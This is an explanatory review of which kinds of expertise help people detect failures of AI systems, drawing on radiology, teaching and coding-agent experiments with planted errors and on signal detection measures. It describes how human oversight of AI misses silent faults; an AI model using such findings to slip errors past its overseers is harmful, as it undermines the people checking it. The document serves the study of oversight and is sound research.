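# What expertise is needed to detect failures of machine-learning systems

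## Kinds of failure, kinds of expertise and how detection is measured

Machine-learning systems learn a task from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. They now read medical scans, rank job applicants, write software and answer questions, and they make mistakes in all of these tasks. Organisations that use them mostly rely on people to catch the mistakes. Researchers and lawmakers call this human oversight, and the European Union's AI Act requires it for systems it classes as high-risk.

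Whether oversight catches a particular fault depends on who could notice it. Suppose a hospital uses software to look for bleeding in head scans. If the software misses a case, a radiologist who opens the scan could see the blood. If the software has become slightly less accurate since the hospital bought a new scanner, the same radiologist could hardly tell, because they see only a few dozen scans a week and most are healthy. A technician with a year of results in a spreadsheet might notice the decline, even without being able to read a scan.

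### Four kinds of failure

The most familiar failure is a single wrong output. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), one person interviewed about everyday AI use recalled a system citing an article that did not exist. Anyone could have discovered this by trying to look up the article.

A system can also get worse over time, usually through drift. Drift is a decline in accuracy caused by changes in the system's inputs or surroundings, as with the hospital's new scanner, and it can occur without any single output looking odd.

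Another kind of failure is a pattern of errors against one group. A hiring tool might score applicants with Turkish names a little below equally qualified applicants with German ones. Each rejection looks defensible because the tool rejects most applicants. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that monitoring for this sort of unfairness means examining many decisions together. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) argue in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* that an overseer can detect unfairness only against a chosen standard. Two possible standards are equal acceptance rates and equal error rates, and the same decisions may meet one and violate the other.

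Finally, a result may look valid but rest on a flawed method. In one of the programming tasks that Dissanayake and colleagues devised, an AI agent (a system that carries out a whole task by itself) wrote code to keep a running total of a member's charges. The code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. It ran, passed the automated checks, and gave correct totals for every member who had never had a refund.

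A silent failure is a fault that triggers no alarm, fails no test and produces no visibly odd result. Drift, group errors and flawed methods are usually silent, and a single wrong output is silent whenever it is plausible enough.

### Who checks, and with what knowledge

A user works with a system for their own purposes. An overseer's job is to notice and correct its failures while it is in use. Engineers build and maintain it, and an auditor examines it for failures without operating it. In an example from *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025), a patient who types to a mental-health chatbot is the user, while the overseer watches the exchanges for signs of danger, such as talk of suicide. One person can hold two roles. A radiologist who reads scans with the help of software is its user, and acts as its overseer when overruling it and reporting the error.

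These people bring four kinds of expertise. Domain expertise is knowledge of the task the system performs, such as reading mammograms or grading essays. Machine-learning expertise is knowledge of how engineers build and test such systems and how the systems typically fail. System familiarity comes from experience with one system and the cases it gets wrong, and a clerk with no technical training may have plenty of it. Monitoring skill is the ability to keep checking a system that is nearly always right.

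Researchers disagree on whether an overseer must be a domain expert. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz and colleagues, 2025) treats oversight as a role for expert judgment, but the expert can be either someone who knows the domain or an "oversight expert" trained in detecting AI failures. The paper states explicitly that oversight experts need not be experts in the system's task. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz and colleagues, 2024) says that overseers "may require a certain degree of expertise" in the task, since a physician with long experience of a disease will more readily recognise a wrong diagnosis. However, its definition of effective oversight does not mention expertise and instead sets four conditions: the power to change the outcome, sufficient knowledge of the situation, control over one's own actions, and the intention to do the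 job properly. Domain expertise is one of several things that help a person meet the first two.

European law also leaves the matter open. Deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system, must assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority", according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, but the clause does not explicitly require domain expertise. Article 14 of the Act is a little more specific. According to Langer, Lazar and Baum, it requires, among other things, that overseers understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its outputs correctly and know when to override them. For the uses in the Act's Annex III, the high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027, after a postponement that the Slovenian regulator AKOS describes in *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*.

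Part of the disagreement disappears once we specify which failure the overseer is meant to catch. Ditz and colleagues imagine a hospital in which one person monitors the system's technical functions in aggregate while medical professionals judge individual outputs. These roles are not fully separate, because whoever tracks the software's accuracy needs to know which outputs were right, and in a hospital doctors usually supply those answers.

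### The steps of detection

To catch a fault, a person has to decide to look, gather evidence that could reveal the fault, recognise what the evidence means, and act on it. Dissanayake and colleagues measured where people fall short. They had 36 people with at least basic Python complete programming tasks with an AI agent. In some tasks the agent delivered code with a seeded error, a fault that the researchers had planted on purpose, which the automated checks let through. This gave 71 cases to follow:

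- In 65 cases the participant did some checking beyond the mandatory automated check.
- In 40 the participant examined a risk specific to the task. In 23 others the checking was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work.
- In 35 the checking produced evidence that exposed the fault.
- In 30 the participant understood that evidence, and in 26 went on to repair the code. Two more repairs came about by other routes.

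A sensible test can still miss a fault. For example, the faulty billing code passes a test with a cancelled charge, even though that test checks a real requirement. A test with a charge and an equal refund exposes the fault, because the balance should be zero. Of the 43 faults that survived, 28 did so because the participant's checks produced no evidence that could have revealed them. Only six survived because the participant never looked further. Failing to look further is probably more common in ordinary work, since the instructions had warned participants that the automated checks were incomplete.

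In other tasks, misses happen at different stages. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* (Wu and Wolfe, 2019) describes an eye-tracking experiment in which clinicians missed lung nodules on chest X-rays. They never looked at about 30% of the nodules they missed, glanced at 25% and passed over them, and looked at 45% for some time but still did not report them.

Gaube and colleagues add that, before any of these steps, the relevant information has to reach the person. An overseer who sees one case at a time has no evidence of drift or group unfairness, however expert they are. Once a fault is found, acting on it requires the authority to overrule or suspend the system and an intervention that is feasible in the time available.

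### Hit rates, false alarms and the threshold between them

Two rates describe how well someone checks. The hit rate, H, is the share of faulty outputs that the checker flags, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of correct outputs that the checker flags. Neither rate means much alone, because a checker who rejects everything catches every error, as the formal model in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) makes explicit. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) says that a test of checking that scores only hits rewards suspicion, and recommends placing true but surprising statements beside the errors.

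Machines that check other machines can fail in this way too. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models review recommendations, half of which contained a planted error. Together the models rejected more than 99% of the faulty recommendations. One model also rejected 58% to 96% of the correct ones, and it rejected more when they came with a more detailed account of how the work was done.

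Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, turns the two rates into two other numbers, sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c):

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. That percentage of the area under the curve lies to the left of the position, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1.

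The theory assumes that every output leaves the checker with some impression of how wrong it looks. Impressions of faulty outputs form one bell curve, impressions of correct outputs form another, and the checker flags any output whose impression lies beyond a threshold. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) explains that sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the means of the two curves in standard deviations. At d′ = 0, the checker cannot tell faulty outputs from correct ones. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold, which lies midway between the curves when c = 0. A checker with a positive c needs strong evidence to flag an output, while one with a negative c flags readily.

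A rate of exactly 0% or 100% makes z infinite, and such rates are common when a test contains few errors. The usual remedy is to add 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of errors, so that five hits out of five count as 5.5 out of 6, or 92%. The same correction applies to false alarms.

A checker with H = 80% and F = 10% has z(H) = 0.84 and z(F) = −1.28, so d′ is about 2.1 and c is about 0.2. If this person checks 1,000 outputs, of which 10 are faulty, they will flag 8 of the faulty outputs and 99 of the 990 correct ones. About one flag in thirteen will be right.

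Overall accuracy is the share of all outputs that the checker judges correctly. This person judges 899 of the 1,000 correctly, fewer than the 990 that someone would get right by approving everything unread. The first three rows below keep d′ at 2.1 and change only the criterion.

| Checker | H | F | c | Faults caught, of 10 | Correct outputs flagged, of 990 | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
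| Suspicious | 95% | 32% | −0.6 | 9.5 | 313 | 69% |
| As in the example | 80% | 10% | 0.2 | 8 | 99 | 90% |
| Trusting | 42% | 1% | 1.3 | 4.2 | 10 | 98% |
| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | none | 0 | 0 | 99% |

When faults are rare, nearly all of a checker's accuracy comes from not flagging correct outputs, so accuracy can rise even as the hit rate falls to zero.

The best row depends on how much harm each kind of error does. In the standard theory, a checker should flag an output when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a faulty output as from a correct one. If only errors do harm, β is the odds against a fault multiplied by the harm of a false alarm and divided by the harm of a miss. With one fault per hundred outputs, those odds are 99 to 1. The checker in the example behaves as if β were about 1.6 (the natural logarithm of β is c times d′), which is the right threshold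 if a miss does about 62 times as much harm as a false alarm. That ratio is arguably too low for an overlooked brain haemorrhage and far too high for a misspelt product description.

Sensitivity can be close to zero even when people intervene often. In the experiment reported in *Putting a human in the loop*, people supervising an algorithm could adjust its recommendations. They adjusted 64% of the recommendations with smaller errors and 60% of those with large errors. If the large errors are the faults to catch, d′ is about −0.1.

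d′ depends on the faults as well as the checker. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) reports that stricter security settings in commercial face-recognition software produced fewer false matches, but that reviewers found the remaining ones harder to spot. Improving a system can therefore lower its reviewers' hit rate.

The criterion also shifts with circumstances. In the field experiment in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people who labelled images missed fewer targets but raised more false alarms when the share of targets rose from 20% to 50%. Hit rates from laboratories therefore call for caution. Dissanayake and colleagues put a defect in four of every six tasks, which gave participants good reason to be suspicious. The same people would probably catch a smaller share of the faults if only one output in a hundred were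 faulty.

Expertise may affect sensitivity but not the criterion. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) gave 290 people word puzzles in which they judged whether a given theme was present, so a hit meant finding a theme, not catching an AI error. Participants were about equally accurate with and without AI recommendations, but those who received recommendations needed less evidence to say yes. People who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their criterion was no different. The participants were lay people solving puzzles, a task quite different from a radiologist's work, but the result suggests that knowing a subject and knowing when to object are separate abilities.

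### Automation bias and complacency

People who know enough to catch a fault may still let it through because of automation bias, which means following a machine's advice, or relying on the absence of a warning, against the available evidence. The standard definition, which *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes in a discussion of hiring software, covers omission errors, in which people overlook a problem because the machine did not detect it, and commission errors, in which they follow wrong advice. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment that found both. When the software failed to give an alert, participants missed 28.7% more prescribing errors than in a control condition without it. They also acted on false alerts.

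Automation complacency is checking an automated system too little because it has been reliable. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* defines it as monitoring an automated system less often than one should and performing worse as a result. A complacent overseer tends to fail at the first step, deciding to look. Automation bias can occur later, when contrary evidence is already on the screen but the overseer discounts it. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments on both and concluded that they overlap and that attention is central to each. They found both in experts as well as novices, so monitoring skill counts here as a separate kind of expertise.

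Warnings about automation bias can make people distrust a system too much. The AI Act requires providers to make overseers aware of automation bias, but does not specifically mention the opposite error of relying on a system too little. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that this may lead providers to design systems that encourage overseers to overcorrect. If overseers respond only by flagging more readily, the criterion c falls, hits and false alarms both rise, and sensitivity, d′, does not change.

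## Checking a single output: what knowledge of the subject contributes

When software marks a spot on a mammogram as suspicious, an experienced radiologist can look at the image, decide what the spot is, and compare that judgment with the mark. If the two differ, one of them is wrong, and the radiologist has a reason to look again. A student a few months into training may have no judgment of their own to compare. They see a pale patch and conclude that it is suspicious mainly because the software marked it, so they are relying on the output they are supposed to be checking.

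Sánchez (2026) draws a similar contrast in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning. In what Sánchez calls calibrated reliance, clinicians form hypotheses before they consult the system, treat its output as one item of evidence and look into any disagreement. In uncalibrated reliance, they anchor on the output and defer to it when they disagree. Sánchez proposes these as the two ends of a continuum. Calibrated reliance depends largely on stored knowledge, including what psychologists call illness scripts, which link the people likely to get a disease with what it does in the body and the signs and symptoms it causes. An experienced doctor can quickly recognise that a patient fits a script without using the software.

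### When deferring makes sense

It can be reasonable for people who know little about a subject to defer to software. Suppose that software sorts 1,000 scans into normal and abnormal and gets 50 of them wrong. A novice who is right about 80% of scans, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the software's, will disagree with it 230 times. The software is wrong in only 40 of those cases, so overruling it every time would fix 40 errors and create 190. A radiologist who is right about 95% of scans will disagree with the software 95 times, and the software will be wrong in half of those cases. If the radiologist is right about 99% of scans, the software will be wrong in about five-sixths of their disagreements.

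On these assumptions, when a checker and a system disagree, the checker is more likely to be wrong unless they are the more accurate of the two. That condition gets harder to meet as systems improve. People can do better than this calculation implies if they overrule the system only when they are sure of themselves.

Radiologists seem to hold on to the judgments they are sure of. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), three breast radiologists judged 758 mammograms without AI and, after a six-week break, again with it. They scored each image from 1 to 5, with 5 meaning a definite cancer. With AI, the first readers dropped 30% of the suspicions they had earlier scored 3, but only 3% of those they had scored 4. The second reader dropped 48% and 10%. Faint signs were also easier to give up, with the first readers dropping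 29% of suspicions that involved a distortion of the tissue and 8% of those that involved calcium deposits. Most of the dropped suspicions had been false alarms, but after discussing the flagged images, the group missed 39 cancers with AI that they had found without it, and found 16 that they had previously missed.

### Four experiments with wrong advice

Giving people with different levels of experience the same wrong output shows most clearly what knowledge adds. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. With each mammogram they saw a suggested grade that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every experience level graded about 80%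 of the mammograms correctly, so their accuracy on those cases did not distinguish beginners from experts. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right a little less than half the time, and the others a quarter of the time or less.

The radiologists saw a suggestion with every mammogram, so the experiment does not show how many of the 12 they would have got wrong unaided. Sánchez counts it among the studies that are too small or too limited in design to establish how large such effects are in practice.

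In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine readers, three at each of three levels of experience, searched 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery that can burst. They read every scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with marks from commercial software and once without. In ten of the scans, the software had marked at least one aneurysm that was not there. The false marks fell on normal anatomy that resembles an aneurysm, such as a looping vessel or a funnel-shaped widening where a small branch leaves an artery.

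The very experienced readers, all certified neuroradiologists, dismissed as many of these falsely marked places with the software as without it. The least experienced readers, with a year or less of neuroradiology, dismissed far fewer with it. They recommended a further MRI scan for 21 of the 30 false marks, compared with 9 without the software. The software also helped this group find real aneurysms, raising the share they found from 69% to 100%.

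Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, tested 20 radiology residents, ten in their first three years of training and ten in their last two. The advanced residents had all completed a breast radiology rotation. ChatGPT generated the 15 cases, which were written descriptions of breast-imaging findings without images, and two radiologists checked them. Each case came with an AI estimate of cancer risk that was either about right or wrong by 33 to 80 percentage points. The residents had to choose a next step, such as a biopsy or a follow-up scan. In the cancer cases, those in their first three years chose correctly 92% of the time when the estimate was right and 48% of the time when it was wrong.

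*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) used a poor AI system, which was right about only 12 of 21 X-ray examinations of arms and hands. 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones were each assigned three examinations. They judged the images first without AI feedback, then with a heatmap of the areas that had most influenced the system, and finally with the system's diagnosis. Students reported changing their minds after 32.7% of the diagnoses, and qualified radiographers after 19.3%.

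The table shows how each group performed when the AI's output was wrong. The comparison column gives the result with correct output in the first and third experiments, and without AI in the other two.

| Experiment and measure | Checkers | Comparison | With wrong output | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues: correct BI-RADS grade | Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | −59.9 |
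| | Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | −56.5 |
| | Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | −36.8 |
| Kim and colleagues: false mark rated as certainly no aneurysm | Inexperienced | 63.3% | 23.3% | −40.0 |
| | Moderately experienced | 60.0% | 46.7% | −13.3 |
| | Very experienced | 63.3% | 63.3% | 0 |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues: correct next step | Early residents | 77.3% | 45.3% | −32.0 |
| | Advanced residents | 90.7% | 89.3% | −1.4 |
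| Rainey and colleagues: correct diagnosis | Students | 59.0% | 49.4% | −9.6 |
| | Radiographers | 68.6% | 64.3% | −4.3 |

In every experiment, the more experienced people lost less. The evidence is weakest for the radiographers, because the two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly and many participants viewed the X-rays on their phones. The aneurysm study had only three readers at each level, so the zero in the table does not rule out a modest effect.

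Wrong advice barely affected residents in their fourth and fifth years, but it did affect very experienced radiologists. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of this. The residents read a description in which someone had already picked out the relevant findings, so they only had to know what the findings implied. A radiologist reading a mammogram has to find the abnormality first and then choose between neighbouring grades. The residents' ratings suggest that those in their fourth and fifth years noticed the errors. On a scale from 1 to 5, their median confidence was 5 in correct AI estimates and 1 in wrong ones. For early residents, the medians were 4 and 3.

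None of these experiments isolates the effect of domain expertise. Nobody can randomly assign people to fifteen years of radiology, and besides learning about images in those years, senior doctors get used to overruling others and may see more software fail. Doctors can also be too independent of a model. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic cases and doctors without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. The doctors with access evidently left a lot of good advice unused, though it is unclear from the scores whether they rejected it or never obtained it.

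The aneurysm study also tested only one kind of error. The software marked aneurysms that did not exist, but the scans included no real ones that it had overlooked. Many readers said they trusted that the manufacturer had tuned the software to miss very little, and they showed little concern about what it might miss. Their knowledge of vessels helped them dismiss a false mark because the mark showed them where to look. To find an overlooked aneurysm, an expert has to search the whole scan without the software's help.

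### Errors that experts let through

People who know enough to correct an error can still correct less of it because of where they think it came from. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts a piece of student work with a deliberately wrong mark. They told some of the experts that a person had given the mark and others that an AI system had, and they separately varied whether the mark was too harsh or too lenient. More than 1,300 teachers in Greece took part, according to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*.

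The researchers measured how far each teacher's revised mark remained from an objective rating. When the original mark was too harsh, the remaining gap was 22% larger if the mark was labelled as the AI's than if it was labelled as a colleague's. For marks that were too lenient, the label made no statistically detectable difference.

The researchers assigned the labels at random, so teachers in each condition had the same knowledge of marking on average. They differed in how far they acted on that knowledge. In the researchers' analysis, more than half of the effect came from teachers crediting the algorithm with greater ability and responsibility when it was harsh. Megalokonomou suggests that people see strictness in a machine as competence. The finding about teachers' beliefs is less secure than the 22%, because the researchers measured those beliefs and did not assign them.

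Monash Business School reports that the teachers least likely to challenge a harsh AI mark were younger, had postgraduate qualifications or called themselves confident with technology. This does not show that expertise causes deference, because a postgraduate degree does not make someone better at marking schoolwork. But a school that chose people to check AI marks by their degrees or their confidence with technology could easily choose the wrong people.

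Some errors get past experts because nothing about them attracts attention. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial at a paediatric emergency department, published as a preprint in October 2026. The researchers randomly assigned 153 children to have their discharge documents assembled from templates, as usual, or drafted by a language model. Doctors checked the AI drafts before signing them. The researchers could analyse 117 cases, 58 of them with AI drafts. The model made the errors itself, so the trial avoids the artificiality of planted ones.

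The doctors removed 18 of the 22 statements the model had added without support in the record, but caught only 6 of the 22 abbreviations it had expanded wrongly. A doctor who has just examined a child is likely to notice a symptom the child never had. A wrongly expanded abbreviation reads like any other medical phrase. "MS", for example, can stand for multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis, and either would look normal in a medical record. The doctors presumably knew what the abbreviations meant, so they probably missed the errors because they read too quickly.

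Assessors found no seriously consequential discrepancy in any of the final records, so the missed errors did little damage. But the trial suggests that counting corrections is an unreliable way to measure oversight, because doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts and still missed most errors of one type.

### Disagreement about what counts as an error

So far we have assumed that everyone would recognise an error once someone pointed it out. This is reasonable when a system marks an aneurysm that does not exist, but much less so for decisions such as whether to order another test today or wait until tomorrow.

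Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, had AI systems make decisions step by step in replayed hospital cases. In a pilot, ten annotators with clinical backgrounds reviewed the same 50 decisions, each flagged by an AI judge as the first error in its case, and judged whether each contained an error that needed correcting. Their agreement (Fleiss' κ) was 0.28.

Fleiss' κ (kappa) measures how much more often raters agree than they would by chance:

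κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the average share of pairs of raters who give the same answer. Pₑ is the share who would do so if everyone answered at random in the same overall proportions. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and a κ of 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Suppose the annotators could answer only yes or no, and said yes 70% of the time. Two of them would agree by chance in 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of cases. A κ of 0.28 would then mean that they agreed in about 70% of cases.

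Agreement was lower on whether a decision could do moderate or severe harm (κ = 0.16), and close to chance on whether it was unacceptable (κ = 0.04). The choice of cases probably lowered both figures. The AI judge had already flagged all 50 decisions as wrong, so the set contained few clearly sound decisions that everyone could agree on.

Agreement also depends on what the experts are asked. In the main study, groups of three annotators agreed fairly well on whether an AI system's final diagnosis was acceptable. Krippendorff's α, a related measure that also runs from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.63. For the clinical validity of each decision, it was only 0.28. Experts seem to agree more about the right answer than about which steps a reasonable colleague could have taken to reach it.

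This limits what a hit rate can mean, because someone has to decide which outputs are faulty before counting how many a checker caught. In the main study, the clinicians' combined verdict confirmed an error in only 84 of 150 events that the AI judge had selected. A doctor who accepted one of the other 66 would have missed an error only by the AI judge's standard. When the standard is this uncertain, adding a second checker may help more than using a more senior one, which is one reason Swedish breast screening has two radiologists read each mammogram.

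### Noticing an error and acting on it

Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, tested an AI system of the same name that scores teaching videos. They measured separately whether experts disagreed with a wrong output and whether they changed their own verdict. Twelve experts with university degrees and teaching experience watched 12 videos and scored each from 1 to 5 on ten aspects, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw the system's scores and reasons, stated how far they agreed, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had altered some of the system's scores by at least two points. They told the experts that the system could be wrong, but did not mention the planted errors.

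If we count a low agreement rating as a catch, the experts caught 44% of the 26 valid planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct scores. That gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.1 and a criterion (c) of about 0.7, so they needed fairly strong evidence before they objected. They caught 29% of the two-point errors, 41% of the three-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors. They also caught 40% of the scores that were too low, compared with 51% of those that were too high. This fits the finding that teachers correct an AI's mark less fully when it is too harsh, although EduPanel's experts had no human-labelled scores for comparison.

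The experts revised their own scores in 21% of cases where the system's score was a planted error and 17% of cases where it was correct. The paper concludes that experts often recognise a bad output without changing their rating. However, the experts had recorded their own scores before they saw the system's, so an expert who spotted a planted error had no need to change anything.

Many workplaces do the opposite and let the machine's output stand unless someone overrules it. An expert who has doubts but does nothing then lets the error through. Kim and colleagues found two pressures that might lead even confident experts to do this, and more knowledge of aneurysms would not remove either. Two of their radiologists said the possible legal consequences would make them feel compelled to order a follow-up for a finding the software had marked, even if they doubted it. Another said that referring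 doctors become uneasy when they hear of such a mark, and that the radiologist then has to justify disagreeing with it.

EduPanel also shows how narrow expertise can be. In a video about meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, the narrator placed DNA copying in the wrong phase. The system correctly pointed this out. All 12 experts had accepted the explanation as essentially right, because their expertise was in teaching and the error required knowledge of biology. One commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. The researchers had excluded planted errors that required such outside knowledge, so the 44% applies only to errors that an expert could verify from the video itself.

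### Planted errors and real ones

Most of these experiments contained far more errors than people usually meet at work. In the mammography experiment, 30% of the last 40 suggestions were wrong, and in the study of residents, half of the estimates were wrong. This is a good reason to doubt that the absolute rates measured in these experiments apply in practice, but it is hard to say whether those rates are too high or too low.

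Frequent errors put people on their guard, much as frequent targets did for the image labellers mentioned earlier, so hit rates in these tests may be higher than they would be in practice. In the radiographers' study, average trust in the AI fell by 0.7 points on a five-point scale over just three examinations. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues saw a large shift in radiologists' readings when cancers, rather than AI errors, were frequent. Half of their mammograms showed cancer, whereas ordinary screening finds about five or six cancers per 1,000 women, according to the Swedish trial that Sánchez reviews. Their radiologists, reading without AI, identified 81% of the cancers and correctly cleared 67% of the healthy women. In routine screening years earlier, the original radiologists had read the same images and identified 61% of the cancers and cleared 98% of the healthy women.

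The researchers think that their readers gradually realised how common cancer was and became readier to flag it. This fits the fall in c, which measures reluctance to flag cancer, from about 0.9 in routine screening to −0.2 in the laboratory study. But readers in the study were also worse at telling cancer from healthy tissue, with d′ falling from about 2.4 to 1.3. The original radiologists knew about earlier biopsies and reported symptoms, while the study's readers had neither this information nor earlier images for comparison.

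That second effect suggests that experiments can underestimate experts. Participants often work with unfamiliar software and without the patient's history, and they know that no patient will suffer if they are careless. Some researchers also build trust before they introduce errors. Dratsch and colleagues began with ten correct suggestions, and Kim and colleagues with five correct sample cases.

Errors are also more common in some real tasks than the objection assumes. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) reports that only 33% of summaries written by GPT-4, now an old model, were free of errors and that 42% contained invented information, though most of the errors had little potential for harm. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Pimenta, 2025) reports invented information in 1.47% of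 nearly 13,000 sentences from another system. This figure is much lower, but it is per sentence rather than per summary. If errors fell at random at that rate, about a quarter of 20-sentence summaries would contain at least one. A doctor who reviews such summaries all day would see errors regularly, while a radiologist with a good screening program might go for days without seeing one.

Judging by figures from real use, laboratory studies do not seem to greatly overestimate or underestimate how many errors people catch. Doctors in the discharge trial caught 27% of one type of error and 82% of another. Chen, Jiang and colleagues cite a deployment in which 67 of 115 actively harmful AI recommendations reached the final clinical documentation, so at most 42% were stopped.

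Comparisons between groups are safer than absolute rates, because beginners and experts in the same experiment faced the same share of errors. But when errors are rare, an organisation may not notice the difference between beginners and experts. If the rates from the mammography experiment still held when only 1% of suggestions were wrong, inexperienced radiologists would grade about 79% of mammograms correctly and very experienced ones about 82%, even though the very experienced group would overcome more than twice as many of the wrong suggestions. The rates might not hold, because an expert's advantage comes from judging each case afresh, and someone who has found the software right a thousand times in a row may stop doing so.

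## Checking finished work by AI agents: software and data analysis

A radiologist who doubts a mark on a mammogram can look at the image again and form an opinion of it. But someone who has asked an AI agent for a billing program would have to write the program themselves to find out independently what it should contain, which is the work they used the agent to avoid.

They also see little of how the agent works. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent Claude Code, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Each instruction led to around ten actions on average, such as reading files, editing code and running commands. Users with more expertise had more output to check, typically 3,200 words per instruction, compared with 600 for novices.

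A user can easily see whether the program runs and passes its tests, but tests cover only the cases that someone thought of. If the agent also writes the tests, they may be based on the same misunderstanding of the task as the program.

Checking software can draw on two kinds of domain expertise: knowledge of programming and knowledge of the subject the program deals with, such as how a gym handles refunds. Researchers have found evidence that each matters, but the studies measured quite different things.

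### Silent defects in code

In the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, each participant used an agent to write six short functions that a gym might need. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and had a silent defect in two others. In the remaining two, it had an obvious fault that made the automated checks fail, and a comment explained the problem. Participants repaired 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%), but the repair rate varied widely between defects.

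| What the function should do | Silent defect | Input that exposes it | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total each member's charges | Ignores refunds | A charge and an equal refund | 9 of 12 |
| Merge duplicate class tags | Separates "HIIT" and "hiit" again when sorting | Tags that differ only in capital letters | 6 of 12 |
| Order a waiting list | Keeps a member's first listed request, even if another was made earlier | An earlier request further down the list | 5 of 11 |
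| Report each machine's status | Keeps the first listed reading, even if another is newer | A newer reading further down the log | 4 of 12 |
| List who attended each class | Drops members from their second class | A member who attends two classes | 3 of 12 |
| Merge overlapping classes in a room | Also merges classes that merely touch | A class that starts just as another ends | 1 of 12 |

The last defect was a single extra character. The function takes the classes booked in a room and merges any that overlap into one block of time. If yoga runs from 9:00 to 10:00 and spinning from 10:00 to 11:00, they do not overlap, so the function should leave them separate. The agent's code returned one block from 9:00 to 11:00 because it merged two classes if the second started before *or at* the time the first ended (`<=` in Python), instead of only before (`<`).

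Most tests would not reveal this fault, because it appears only when the second class starts exactly when the first ends. The faulty code correctly merges the classes if the second starts at 9:30, when they overlap, and correctly keeps them separate if it starts at 10:15. Participants spent an average of almost nine minutes on this task, compared with about six on the billing task, so haste does not explain why they did so much worse.

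Programming experience may not help much in finding this fault. Textbook versions of the exercise often merge intervals that touch, so the faulty line could look normal to an experienced programmer. A participant had to consider the purpose of a class timetable to see that the line was wrong.

Across all six tasks, though, participants who rated their Python skills higher repaired more defects. Beginners repaired 16.7%, intermediate programmers 39.1%, and even advanced programmers only 57.1%. The trend is plausible, but the percentages are rough because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and each faced at most two silent defects. The beginners' figure represents about two repairs.

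People who often delegated multi-step tasks to AI agents were not detectably more thorough or more successful than people who rarely did. However, the researchers had planted the defects themselves, so participants who had learned how real agents tend to go wrong may have had little opportunity to use that knowledge.

### Confidence and effort

Participants who missed a defect rarely suspected it. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had repaired the defect. One participant ran the test cases and the automated check, and said that "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct".

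Asking people how thoroughly they had checked was more informative when each person's answer was compared with their own usual ratings. Sixteen participants repaired one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated their checking 0.93 points higher on a five-point scale for the task in which they succeeded. Comparing ratings between people was much less useful because some people give higher ratings than others.

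Participants also spent longer on tasks in which they caught the defect, averaging 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8 when they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the defect. They typed for a smaller share of their time on these tasks, which fits with reading and thinking, but they could also have been waiting or distracted.

An obvious failure seems to make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants repaired 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task in which the checks had failed, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so they are weak evidence that a single success is enough to restore misplaced trust, though they fit the pattern of automation complacency.

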